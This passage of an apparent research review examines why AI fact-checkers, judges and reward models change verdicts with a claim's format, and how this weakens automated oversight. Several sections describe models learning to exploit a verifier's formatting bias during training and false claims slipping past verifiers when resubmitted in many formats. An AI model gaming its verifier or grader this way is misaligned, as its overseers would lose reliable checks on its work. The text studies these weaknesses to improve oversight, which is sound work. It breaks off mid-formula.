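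The evidence is weakest for the true-or-false statements, the task closest to fact-checking. For GPT-4o, the correlation between format distance and agreement on these statements ranged from −0.12 to −0.20, too weak to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so nobody outside OpenAI could test what role they play. A model's confidence in its answer was a better predictor of its consistency across formats, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.49 for GPT-4o on these statements and 0.51 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1-8B, as one would expect if format mostly changes low-confidence answers.

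### Changing the activations directly

Liu and Chu went a step further by intervening in the activations. Their analysis starts from an approximate limit on how much a new prompt can change the probability of an answer:

> |change in log-probability| ≤ sensitivity × activation distance

Here "sensitivity" is how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the activations. If either factor is close to zero, the answer can barely change. Llama 3.2-3B moved prompts with the same meaning apart, increasing the distance between them from almost nothing in the first layer to about 70 in the last.

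A high limit allows the answer to change but doesn't mean that it will, and the approximation is least reliable when the distance is large. So Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the model became less sensitive to the choice of prompt.

This is the causal test that Kang and colleagues lack, but it can't separate the effect of form from that of meaning. Making two sets of activations identical should make the answers more alike whether the activations differed in form, meaning or both. The experiment also varied the prompt template rather than a claim, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

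Activations can also change without affecting the answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how parts of a prompt combine to influence the output of 50 open models. Small changes to the prompt could greatly alter these interactions while the output stayed the same. A large internal change alone is therefore weak evidence that a verdict will flip.

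### Does training on many layouts help?

If models are inconsistent because they have seen too few layouts, training them on more layouts should help. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B separately on each of four tasks, with every training question in all eight layouts. The model often became more consistent on new questions in those layouts. Inconsistency fell most on science questions with worked examples in the prompt, from 84% to 33%.

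The training had no clear benefit on the true-or-false statements. Inconsistency fell under one style of prompt (from 48% to 42%), stayed the same under another, and rose under the other two, in one case from 24% to 34%. The model had only 20 statements to train on, so this is only weak evidence that such training can't work.

Kang and colleagues also gave the trained model commonsense questions it had already seen, but in 32 new layouts. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, but inconsistency also rose, from 18% to 21%. The model had learned more of the answers but had not learned to give them reliably in every layout.

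Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had more success with a larger and more varied training set in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. After training on all four forms, the model GLM4-9B answered 19.6% of test questions correctly in every form, up from 12.1%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone made little difference, so the variety seems to have mattered. The test used the same four forms as the training, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that training on some layouts may fail to help with others.

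### When true and false become harder to separate

Unfamiliar text could also make it harder for a model to use what it has learned. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to detect from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activations contain information about truth, even if the model doesn't use it in its answer.

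They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. To make statements less familiar, they added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. They also negated some statements, which reverses the correct answer.

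They estimated familiarity from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

> perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. For models with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that high-perplexity statements contained word sequences that were rarer in those data.

In Llama 3.1-8B, AUC on simple statements started at 0.96 or above and fell as perplexity rose. The same happened across ten models and four datasets, though the decline was slight in some cases, such as Gemma 3 4B. The decline was about as steep on questions the model normally answered correctly as on the full set.

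Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each kind of altered statement, which largely avoided the problem of the probe, rather than the model, failing on unfamiliar text. A poor score then means the information was missing from the activations or had become harder for that kind of probe to find. Some of it may also have been missing from the text, since enough typos can make a name unrecognizable.

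Unfamiliarity doesn't explain everything Haller and colleagues found. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered AUC more than the other changes did. Topics with lower perplexity weren't reliably more robust. The results for model size conflicted. The probe's performance fell most steeply in the largest model, Llama 3.1-70B, but when the researchers asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones were slightly more robust.

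The study didn't rewrite any statements as lists, triples or tables, so it doesn't show how familiar those formats are to the model. Perplexity may be a poor measure of that familiarity. JSON repeats its column names in every row, which makes many tokens easy to predict and lowers perplexity, even if the model has rarely seen that kind of fact in JSON.

### Fifteen formats, fifteen clusters

*Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the closest look at activations across very different formats. It describes the same logic circuits in 15 ways, including ordinary English, Boolean formulas, a list of connections and a matrix. The model had to work out how many of a circuit's outputs would change if one input were switched.

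Qwen3-32B solved 100% of the problems when they were written as Boolean formulas, 89% in English and 28% as matrices. Its activations also formed a separate cluster for each format. In the last layer, format accounted for 96.8% of the variance in the activations, and differences between the circuits accounted for the other 3.2%. The silhouette score was 0.93, where 1 means the groups are perfectly separate.

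Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the way a problem is written limits what the model can do with it. The accuracy figures may support that view, but the clusters don't, because the activations for Boolean formulas, English and lists of connections were in separate clusters and the model still scored 89% or more with each. GPT-5-chat solved every problem in all three formats.

A small share of the variance in a model's activations can be enough to determine the correct verdict. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 100 for a table and 0 for a sentence, and the second is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If there are as many tables as sentences and as many true claims as false ones, format accounts for 99.99% of the variance, but the second number still gives the correct verdict every time.

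The method also made clusters likely, because Yang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt. Symbols that appear throughout one format would shift its average away from the others. The clusters were just as clear at layer 0, with a silhouette score of 0.94, before the model had processed the meaning.

Some of the lowest accuracies may simply reflect problems with the test items. The printed example of one format, a step-by-step trace, gives the values of each gate's inputs but apparently not their sources, so nobody could work out from it what switching an input would do. Qwen3-32B scored 12.5% on this format, its lowest among the 15. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-chat both scored 21.25% on each of two other formats, and such a close match between different models also suggests a problem with the items.

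### One judgment, two forms of answer

A model could also understand a claim equally well in both formats but still go wrong when it turns its judgment into an answer. Feldhus and colleagues studied this last stage by asking five open models to judge the same items both with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a label such as "yes" or "no". The items included sentences to check for grammar, pairs of sentences to compare and chatbot answers to assess.

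The researchers first traced which connections inside a model affected its rating. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring no more than 200 connections recovered nearly all of the judgment. (Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million such connections for one task.) They then traced the connections that affected labels and compared the two sets. They call the parts used for both ratings and labels, mostly in the middle and later layers, the Latent Evaluator, and the parts used for only one, mostly near the end, Task Formatters.

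On this account, the Latent Evaluator produces a judgment and a Task Formatter turns it into a number or a word. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the Latent Evaluator's activations while a model gave an item a high rating, then copied them into a run in which the model would normally have answered "no". If both answer formats use the same judgment, the answer should change to "yes". The table shows how often this happened on two tasks.

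| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | Are two sentences similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.2% | not reported |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7% | 96.8% |

The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models it nearly always failed on the first task, the one closest to checking a claim against evidence. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the judgment was present but got lost among the three competing labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-14B also resisted the transfer with only two labels, and the transfer worked in Qwen2.5-7B with three.

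The researchers acknowledge that a failed transfer could instead mean that ratings and labels don't share the activations they were thought to share. Their best evidence against this is that adjusting the activations along a single direction still shifted the judgment in cases where copying the whole pattern didn't. The case for a shared judgment is therefore strong in one model and plausible in the others.

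It is less clear that AI fact-checkers use the same components. When Feldhus and colleagues switched off the Latent Evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B, the model's ability to grade collapsed, but its accuracy on CREAK, a test of factual verification, rose from 81.5% to 84.0%. In Llama 3.1-8B, CREAK accuracy fell from 78.5% to 47.5%. Some models may use different parts to grade an answer and to recall whether a claim is true.

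The experiment varied the form of the verdict rather than the claim, so it doesn't address errors such as misreading a table, which happen before any Task Formatter is involved. Renaming the prompt's labels did change which connections mattered, while rewording the instructions hardly did. This hints at a link with the input, because labels are what Kang and colleagues altered.

### Comparing the explanations

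These studies, together with the earlier evidence on Markdown, suggest four explanations. A simple model helps to separate them. Suppose a verifier accepts a claim when its score is above zero, and

> score = k × e + b

where e is what the verifier has learned or read about the claim (positive if it favours the claim, negative if it counts against it), k is how well that information gets through in a given format, and b is any push towards "true" that comes from the format itself.

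If a format is unfamiliar, k falls and the verifier becomes worse at telling true claims from false ones. If the verifier has learned to prefer the format's style, b rises and it accepts more claims of both kinds. If the verifier doesn't fully separate a claim's form from its meaning, k and b depend on the particular claim as well as the format. If the problem is at the output stage, the verifier scores the claim correctly but fails to turn the score into the right verdict.

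For example, suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones when they are written as prose. When the same claims are rewritten as tables, it might accept 75% and 25% if it is unfamiliar with tables, or 96% and 20% if it favours them. If form and meaning are entangled, the rates could stay at 90% and 10% while the verifier errs on different claims.

| Explanation | What the verdicts should show | What the activations should show |
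|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | More errors on both true and false claims, especially in rare formats | True and false claims are harder to separate |
| Entangled form and meaning | Errors on different claims in each format | A probe trained on one format works poorly on another |
| Learned preference for a style | More claims accepted in the favoured format, whether true or false | True and false claims are still separable, but both shift towards "true" |
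| Failure at the output stage | The effect changes with the form of the verdict | The same information about truth in both formats, despite different verdicts |

The explanation that fits best differs between studies. Haller and colleagues' results fit unfamiliarity best. Unfamiliarity explains Kang and colleagues' findings less naturally, since "QUESTION:" is a common label. When Moon and colleagues changed the appearance of programs, GPT-4o usually became either more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs or stricter towards both. This looks like a change in b, although many of their changes added a misleading comment. A verifier may also have more than one of these problems.

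A format may also affect the verdict by suggesting a different task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it, and found that both activate some of the same components, which identify the task. Some failures occurred because the model also represented a competing task. A claim in Python might similarly lead a verifier to review the code instead of checking the fact. If so, a more explicit instruction should help, but it wouldn't if the verifier couldn't interpret the format.

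### An experiment to tell them apart

The most informative test would compare probes trained on the same true and false claims in two formats. For example, a researcher could train one probe on sentences and another on tables, then try both on new tables.

If neither probe can separate true from false, the model isn't extracting the information it needs, as the unfamiliarity explanation predicts. If the probe trained on tables succeeds but the one trained on sentences fails, the model represents truth differently in the two formats, which would support entanglement. If both succeed but the verifier still gives different verdicts, the problem arises later in the model's processing. The researcher could then change the form of the answer. If the effect disappears, it probably comes from the output stage, but if the verifier still accepts tables more often under every form, that would suggest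 a learned preference.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the next step would be to intervene on the model's activations. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the standard method, activation patching, with two unfinished sentences. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change.

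To test the effect of format, a researcher would find claims that a verifier judges correctly as sentences but wrongly as tables, then copy activations from the sentence run into the table run. Because the two versions have different numbers of tokens, the researcher would have to copy at a position they share, such as the end of an identical instruction placed after the claim. Copying near the last layer would correct the verdict almost automatically, so the useful result is the earliest layer at which copying works. If it works only in the last layers, the output stage is a likely source of the error.

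Such a test needs controls. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) warns that a change in activations doesn't by itself show that it caused a change in behaviour. It compares patching the five layers that changed most with patching the five that changed least. Here, the researcher should also copy activations from a different true claim. If those activations correct the verdict just as often, the patch may only be making the verifier more likely to answer "true" to any claim.

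Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on two places together. In 171 of 185 runs in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), such an interaction was more than ten times as visible when both places were patched at once. So if no single-layer patch corrects the verdict, the cause may still be spread across several layers.

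## How much does format dependence weaken automated oversight?

Automated oversight uses AI verifiers to grade, filter or train other AI systems. A developer might use a judge to rank two models, a fact-checker to remove false statements from a dataset, or a reward model to score a chatbot's answers so that training favours the better ones. When a change of format alters the verdicts, the harm depends on which job the verifier is doing and on whether the changes cancel out or mostly go in one direction.

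### Random flips and a consistent lean

Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and writes in prose, while model B answers 76% correctly and writes in bullet lists. A developer ranks the two models by the share of their answers that a verifier accepts.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong prose accepted | Wrong lists accepted | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
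| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Random errors | 90% | 10% | 10% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Leans towards lists | 90% | 10% | 30% | 74.0% | 75.6% |

Random errors shrink the gap between the models but leave A ahead. They multiply it by

> J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

which is 0.8 here, so a gap of 4 points becomes 3.2. The developer can make up for that by asking more questions. The lean puts B ahead, and more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

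*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows that random changes in individual verdicts can largely cancel out in the overall score. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts in three identical runs. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, although an average of 21.2% of the outcomes differed between runs. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

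Small score changes can still reorder models whose scores are close. The same three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Ayyagari compared identical runs of the noisier Claude Sonnet judges and found that the membership of a judge's top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons.

Yorke also tried a set of instructions that asked for the verdict without reasoning and left out several other steps. The score fell by 4.1 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The two models' answers stayed the same, so the change came from the instructions and the form of the verdict. The change was systematic, so averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove it.

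Verdict changes in opposite directions can leave the overall pass rate the same, but they still matter to anyone who relies on individual verdicts. Each time a verdict changes between two formats, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the average error rate across the formats is at least half the flip rate. A fact-checker that changes 4% of its verdicts would therefore make an average of at least 20,000 mistakes when filtering a million statements.

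### Several chances to pass

Format dependence can also give a false claim more than one chance to pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of false claims in each of five formats, and someone submits every claim in all five and keeps it if any version passes. If the errors are independent, the share of false claims that get through is

> 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If the verifier makes the same mistakes in every format, the share stays at 5%. The flip rate between formats helps to tell these cases apart:

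| How the errors overlap | Flip rate on false claims, any two formats | False claims that pass at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 0% | 5% |
| 4% of claims pass in every format, other errors independent | 2% | 9% |
| Independent | 9.5% | 23% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

People and systems can mislead the verifier without intending to. A system would do this if it rewrote rejected statements and resubmitted them, as would a researcher who tried several layouts and kept the one with the best score.

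Real errors probably overlap a good deal, because a claim that is hard to check as a sentence is often hard to check as a table. The nearest evidence compares judges rather than formats. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5, and reports that changing the model family or prompt style didn't remove the shared errors. A single judge's errors across five versions of a claim may overlap even more, which would put the true figure closer to 5% than to 23%.

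### How training finds the preferred format

In a common training method, a model writes several answers to the same question, a verifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose the model writes four wrong answers, two in prose and two as lists, and the verifier accepts only the lists. The lists score above average, so training makes the model more likely to write lists.

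The model can learn to write lists through selection alone, without knowing anything about the verifier or intending to mislead it. Selection stops favoring lists once all four answers are lists, because they then get the same score, but by then the model has learned the format and not the right answer.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, most of which trained a model. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, roughly in proportion to J. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76% on a mathematics test when every reward was correct and 72% when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. However, Llama 3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

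Errors tied to a property of the answer, such as its format, can do more damage because a model can learn to produce that property. In controlled tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, the damage depended on how much extra reward the property earned and how often the model already produced it. Chatbots often write lists, so a model in training would quickly learn to exploit a verifier's bias towards lists, but it might never learn to exploit a bias towards triples. The survey also describes a model trained against a verifier that scored each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the apparent progress came from wording.

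### Teaching a reward model to like lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a preference for formatting from a reward model to the chatbot trained with it. They first took answers containing a feature such as a list, removed the feature, and had judges and reward models choose between the two versions. The table shows how often five of these judges and models chose the formatted version, counting a tie as half. One with no preference would score 50%.

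| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

The paper's breakdown into wins and ties implies 71% rather than 75.8% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists. All five favoured bold text, but they disagreed about emojis. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases. The retraining weakened the model's preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists.

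Zhang and colleagues also measured how much data it takes to create a preference for lists. A reward model trained on comparisons with all lists removed chose answers with lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, with the list version marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. Ten times as many pairs raised this only to 79.5%. Each figure comes from 200 test pairs, so the first increase is clear but the second is uncertain.

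A preference that takes so little to create could easily arise by accident. If the people or models that label training data use formatting to break a few ties, the reward model may learn to favor the same formatting everywhere.

Finally, they trained a chatbot based on Llama 3-8B using a reward model that had learned to score bold text and lists more highly. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the reward model's top-ranked answer more likely and its lowest-ranked answer less likely. Another, PPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores new answers during training.

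| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The chatbot used far more formatting, especially when the reward model kept scoring new answers instead of a single batch. Its win rate tripled after three rounds of DPO, while its math score rose by less than 4 points. The win rate comes from a GPT-4 judge that also favors formatting, so it can't show how much the answers improved.

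The added pairs don't explain the whole increase, because in a separate test, a reward model trained without lists or bold text also made a chatbot use more of both. Some of the new lists may have made answers more useful. The experiment shows that training can amplify a preference for formatting, but not that this made the chatbot less accurate.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found a bias related to length and a newly discovered bias towards the styles of particular models. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to suppress the influence of formatting inside a reward model. Suppressing it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on a set of easy comparisons in which the correct answer usually had the better formatting. The reward models had evidently been getting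 some of those comparisons right because of the formatting.

### Choosing what a model learns from

A verifier can also shape a model by selecting its training examples. Gondara and colleagues tested this by changing the form of the judge's score but not the answers. The judge scored about four answers to each of 4,000 prompts. The researchers kept the best answer to each prompt, then selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those.

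Selecting examples by different forms of score produced very different sets. The study's reported average overlap works out to about 16 shared examples between two selections of 400, compared with about 10 by chance, and about 520 between two selections of 2,000, compared with about 260 by chance. Much of this disagreement comes from ties, which are especially common with accept-or-reject verdicts. The researchers broke ties at random, so repeating the selection with the same kind of verdict would also have produced a different set.

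The effect on the trained models was much smaller. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 versions of Qwen3-4B and had four other judges assess them. Using scores from 1 to 5 to select half the training data raised the win rate by 5 to 11 points over random selection, depending on the judge. No scoring format beat another according to more than one judge. Accept-or-reject verdicts did slightly worse than scores from 1 to 5 in all 12 comparisons. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 3 to 5 points, so these results don't show that the formats are equally good.

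In the study, models trained on selected data used Markdown in 38–46% of their answers, compared with 36–40% for models trained on random data. Adjusting for length and Markdown changed the gains by less than 2 points, so a single round of filtering apparently improved the answers and not just their appearance. But a preference for certain formatting has more opportunity to grow when training repeatedly scores new answers.

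### Which verdicts change

Verdicts change most often on close calls. When Yorke repeated the same comparisons, the outcome changed in 43% of those GPT-4.1 had originally called a tie, but in only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern in typed decision models, whose probabilities show how sure they are. Most of the irrelevant cues they tested mainly changed verdicts that the models had been unsure of.

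*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) examined how restating a rule affects AI models' verdicts on it. Four models read conditions from laws, financial guidance and other rules, and decided whether a fixed check could settle each one or it needed judgement. For example, a few lines of code can establish whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". Rhodes called a condition clear if all four models agreed on it and borderline if they didn't. Rhodes then restated the conditions in two ways, by putting neutral wording around the original text according to a fixed rule and by having a language model paraphrase it.

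| Model | Fixed rewording: borderline | Fixed rewording: clear | Paraphrase: borderline | Paraphrase: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |

Under the fixed rewording, GPT-4o and Opus changed their labels about six times as often on borderline conditions as on clear ones, while Llama changed its labels more often on clear conditions. Sonnet showed a large difference only when a model did the paraphrasing. Noise is unlikely to explain the largest figures, because GPT-4o and Opus reproduced 97% and 99% of their labels when Rhodes repeated the original test months later. But that repeat included easy conditions, so the noise on borderline conditions alone may be higher.

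These labels describe what kind of check a rule needs, not whether a claim is true, and both versions were in ordinary English. If true-or-false verdicts behave similarly, a low average flip rate could hide a serious weakness. Suppose 90% of claims are clear and 1% of those verdicts change with format, while 10% are borderline and 30% of those change. The overall flip rate is 3.9%, but the verifier is unreliable on the borderline claims, where people most need its help.

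Stable verdicts can also be wrong. When four models judged the rules of a working credit agent, all of them agreed that a fixed check could settle 41 of the conditions, but they were wrong about seven of those.

More capable judges may handle difficult items better. Across the 16 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), agreement on repeated items fell from 0.943 on one benchmark to 0.911 on a harder one. But answer order affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less on the harder benchmark than on the easier one.

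### Is the problem a small one?

Format dependence probably does little harm when automated judges are used to rank models. The largest effects in the literature mostly come from old or small models, and GPT-4o was more consistent across layouts than most of the smaller models in the same test. Formatting also seems to have little influence on judges when one answer contains a clear mistake, and adjusting the French Compar:IA votes for formatting did not make their ranking a better guide to ability.

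*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this view. Ten AI judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, checked 600 answers to very difficult questions against the known correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning rarely affected it. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers.

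The 96.5% may be too high, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it. An error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. The judges were also given the correct answer, which makes the task much easier than checking a claim from memory. The study also didn't change the format of the answers.

The kind of mistake also changed, even though accuracy stayed stable. With more detailed prompts, the share of errors that were wrong answers accepted as right fell by 28.9 percentage points. At the average error rate, a judge makes about 21 mistakes on 600 answers, so it would accept about six fewer wrong answers and reject about six more right ones. That would hardly affect a ranking. It matters more in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards it, and Gupta and Joshi report that accepting wrong answers does more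 harm than rejecting the same share of right ones.

A verifier can become more consistent and more dependent on format at the same time. Suppose it calls a claim true 60% of the time when the claim is a sentence and 40% of the time when it is a table. At temperature zero, it would always give the likelier verdict, which is "true" for the sentence and "false" for the table. Repeated calls would then agree, but the gap between formats would grow from 20 percentage points to 100. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which analysed more than a million judgements, found a similar effect with prompt wording. Lowering the temperature made a Qwen judge more consistent from one call to the next, but its measured sensitivity to the prompt rose nearly fivefold.

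## How can a verifier be made less dependent on format?

A developer can try to make a verifier less dependent on format by changing the text it receives, the number of versions of each claim it judges, its instructions or its training. For some claims, a program can do part of the checking.

### Converting everything to one format

The simplest remedy is to have a program or another model convert every claim into a canonical form, such as a plain sentence, and to show the verifier only the converted text. If the sentence, list and table versions of a claim are all converted to exactly the same string, the verifier's verdicts on them can differ only through noise.

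Soumik recommends this for comparisons of chatbots but didn't test it. Indirect evidence suggests that it could remove a misleading cue. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) reported in *reWordBench* that, in a popular benchmark for reward models, every correct answer to a mathematics problem gave its result in a typeset box, while every wrong answer gave it under a Markdown heading. When they swapped the two styles, a leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A converter that wrote all the results in the same style would have hidden the cue, although the reward model might still have scored only 73%.

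Converting every claim to the same format makes a verifier's verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct. If the verifier is 90% accurate on sentences and 80% accurate on tables, converting everything to tables lowers its accuracy on the sentences. The developer therefore has to choose the format by measuring the verifier's accuracy in each one on claims with known answers.

Stripping Markdown marks with a program takes almost no computation. Turning free prose into triples, or triples into sentences, usually takes an extra model call, and the model can change the claim, as it did for 8% of triples in the test by Ieng and colleagues. The model may also word the sentence differently depending on whether it started from a list or a table, in which case the original format can still influence the verdict. Comparing the converted strings will reveal these differences.

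Conversion also removes formatting that matters, such as the indentation that groups lines of Python code or a table the user asked for. A judge that grades both correctness and clarity could score correctness on the converted text and clarity on the original.

### Judging several formats and voting

A developer can instead have the verifier judge the same claim in several formats and take the majority verdict. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of claims in each of three formats, its errors are independent, and the only verdicts are "true" and "false". The majority is wrong when at least two of the three verdicts are:

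> 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a verifier has a 10% error rate in each of three formats, taking the majority verdict would cut the rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent, but would leave it at 10% if the verifier makes the same mistakes in every format.

In practice, when one judge votes several times on the same comparison, its errors are partly shared. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this overlap with a correlation, ρ, that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for fully shared ones. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. A formula that allowed for the correlation predicted the accuracy of the votes to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

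Applying the same formula to three formats with 10% errors gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Majority verdict wrong | Formats disagree | All three agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 6.2% | 21.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 9.6% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.7, voting across the three formats lowers the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points and takes three times as many verifier runs. Sending disagreements to a person works better. At a correlation of 0.5, this lowers the error rate from 10% to 3.9% if the person is always right, while voting lowers it to 8.8%. But somebody would have to review 135,000 of every million claims, and nobody would see the 39,000 that the verifier got wrong in all three formats.

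The flip rate shows which row applies. If a verifier has the same error rate e in each format, the flip rate between two formats is

> f = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

With 10% errors, a flip rate of 9% means a correlation of 0.5, and a flip rate of 5.4% means 0.7. (Noise raises the flip rate too, and it counts here because voting can also correct random errors.)

Yang and colleagues repeated the same text, so their judges' errors may overlap more than errors across formats would. Using a panel of different models also helped less than it would have if the models' errors were independent. Dev and colleagues found something similar with 32 transcripts of AI agents at work, where the best panel of three judges was 90.6% accurate, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone.

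### Using agreement as a sign of confidence

Agreement between formats can also show which answers to trust, even if voting corrects few of them. Voss (2026) tested this in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* by giving models the same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV. The models answered each question once per format at temperature zero, and Voss defined confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. If three answers were "1903" and one was "1911", the confidence was 75%.

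Answers were right more than 85% of the time when all four formats agreed, but less than 40% of the time when fewer than three agreed. The models' stated confidence was a much less useful guide to accuracy. Llama 3.3-70B's stated confidence averaged 98.5% on 2,000 questions, but the model got 69.0% of them right.

Voss also compared format agreement with a standard alternative, asking the question five times in one format at a higher temperature and checking how often the answers match. The table shows the AUCs for both methods on TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions. AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

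| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement across four formats | Agreement across five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.85 | not tested |

Voss concludes that format agreement matches repetition with four calls instead of five. The two methods scored about the same for Llama on the easier questions (0.74 for format agreement and 0.75 for repetition), but repetition did better on TableBench for all three models tested with both. Combining the methods raised Llama's score on the easier questions to 0.82, which suggests that they detect partly different errors, though some of the gain may come from the extra answers, since the combination takes nine calls. With format agreement alone, using three formats instead of four lowered Llama's score from 0.74 to 0.72,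 and using two lowered it to 0.67.

Agreement across formats is probably a weaker sign of correctness for true-or-false verdicts than for answers to open questions, because two wrong verdicts on the same claim always match, while two wrong answers to an open question seldom do. A verifier that guessed at random would give the same verdict in all four formats an eighth of the time.

### Predicting which verdicts are unreliable

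Sometimes a whole panel of judges agrees on the wrong answer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to detect such cases without knowing the correct verdicts. Their method, SCUR, gives each verdict a risk score based on three measurements:

- Uncertainty is how close the panel's average preference is to an even split.
- Mismatch rises when a judge's probability differs from what the other judges' responses predict, and also when the judge is unsure.
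- Sensitivity is how far the probabilities move when the answers change places or the grading instructions change.

SCUR converts each measurement into a percentile, from 0 to 1, by comparing it with other items. If the percentiles are u, c and s, then

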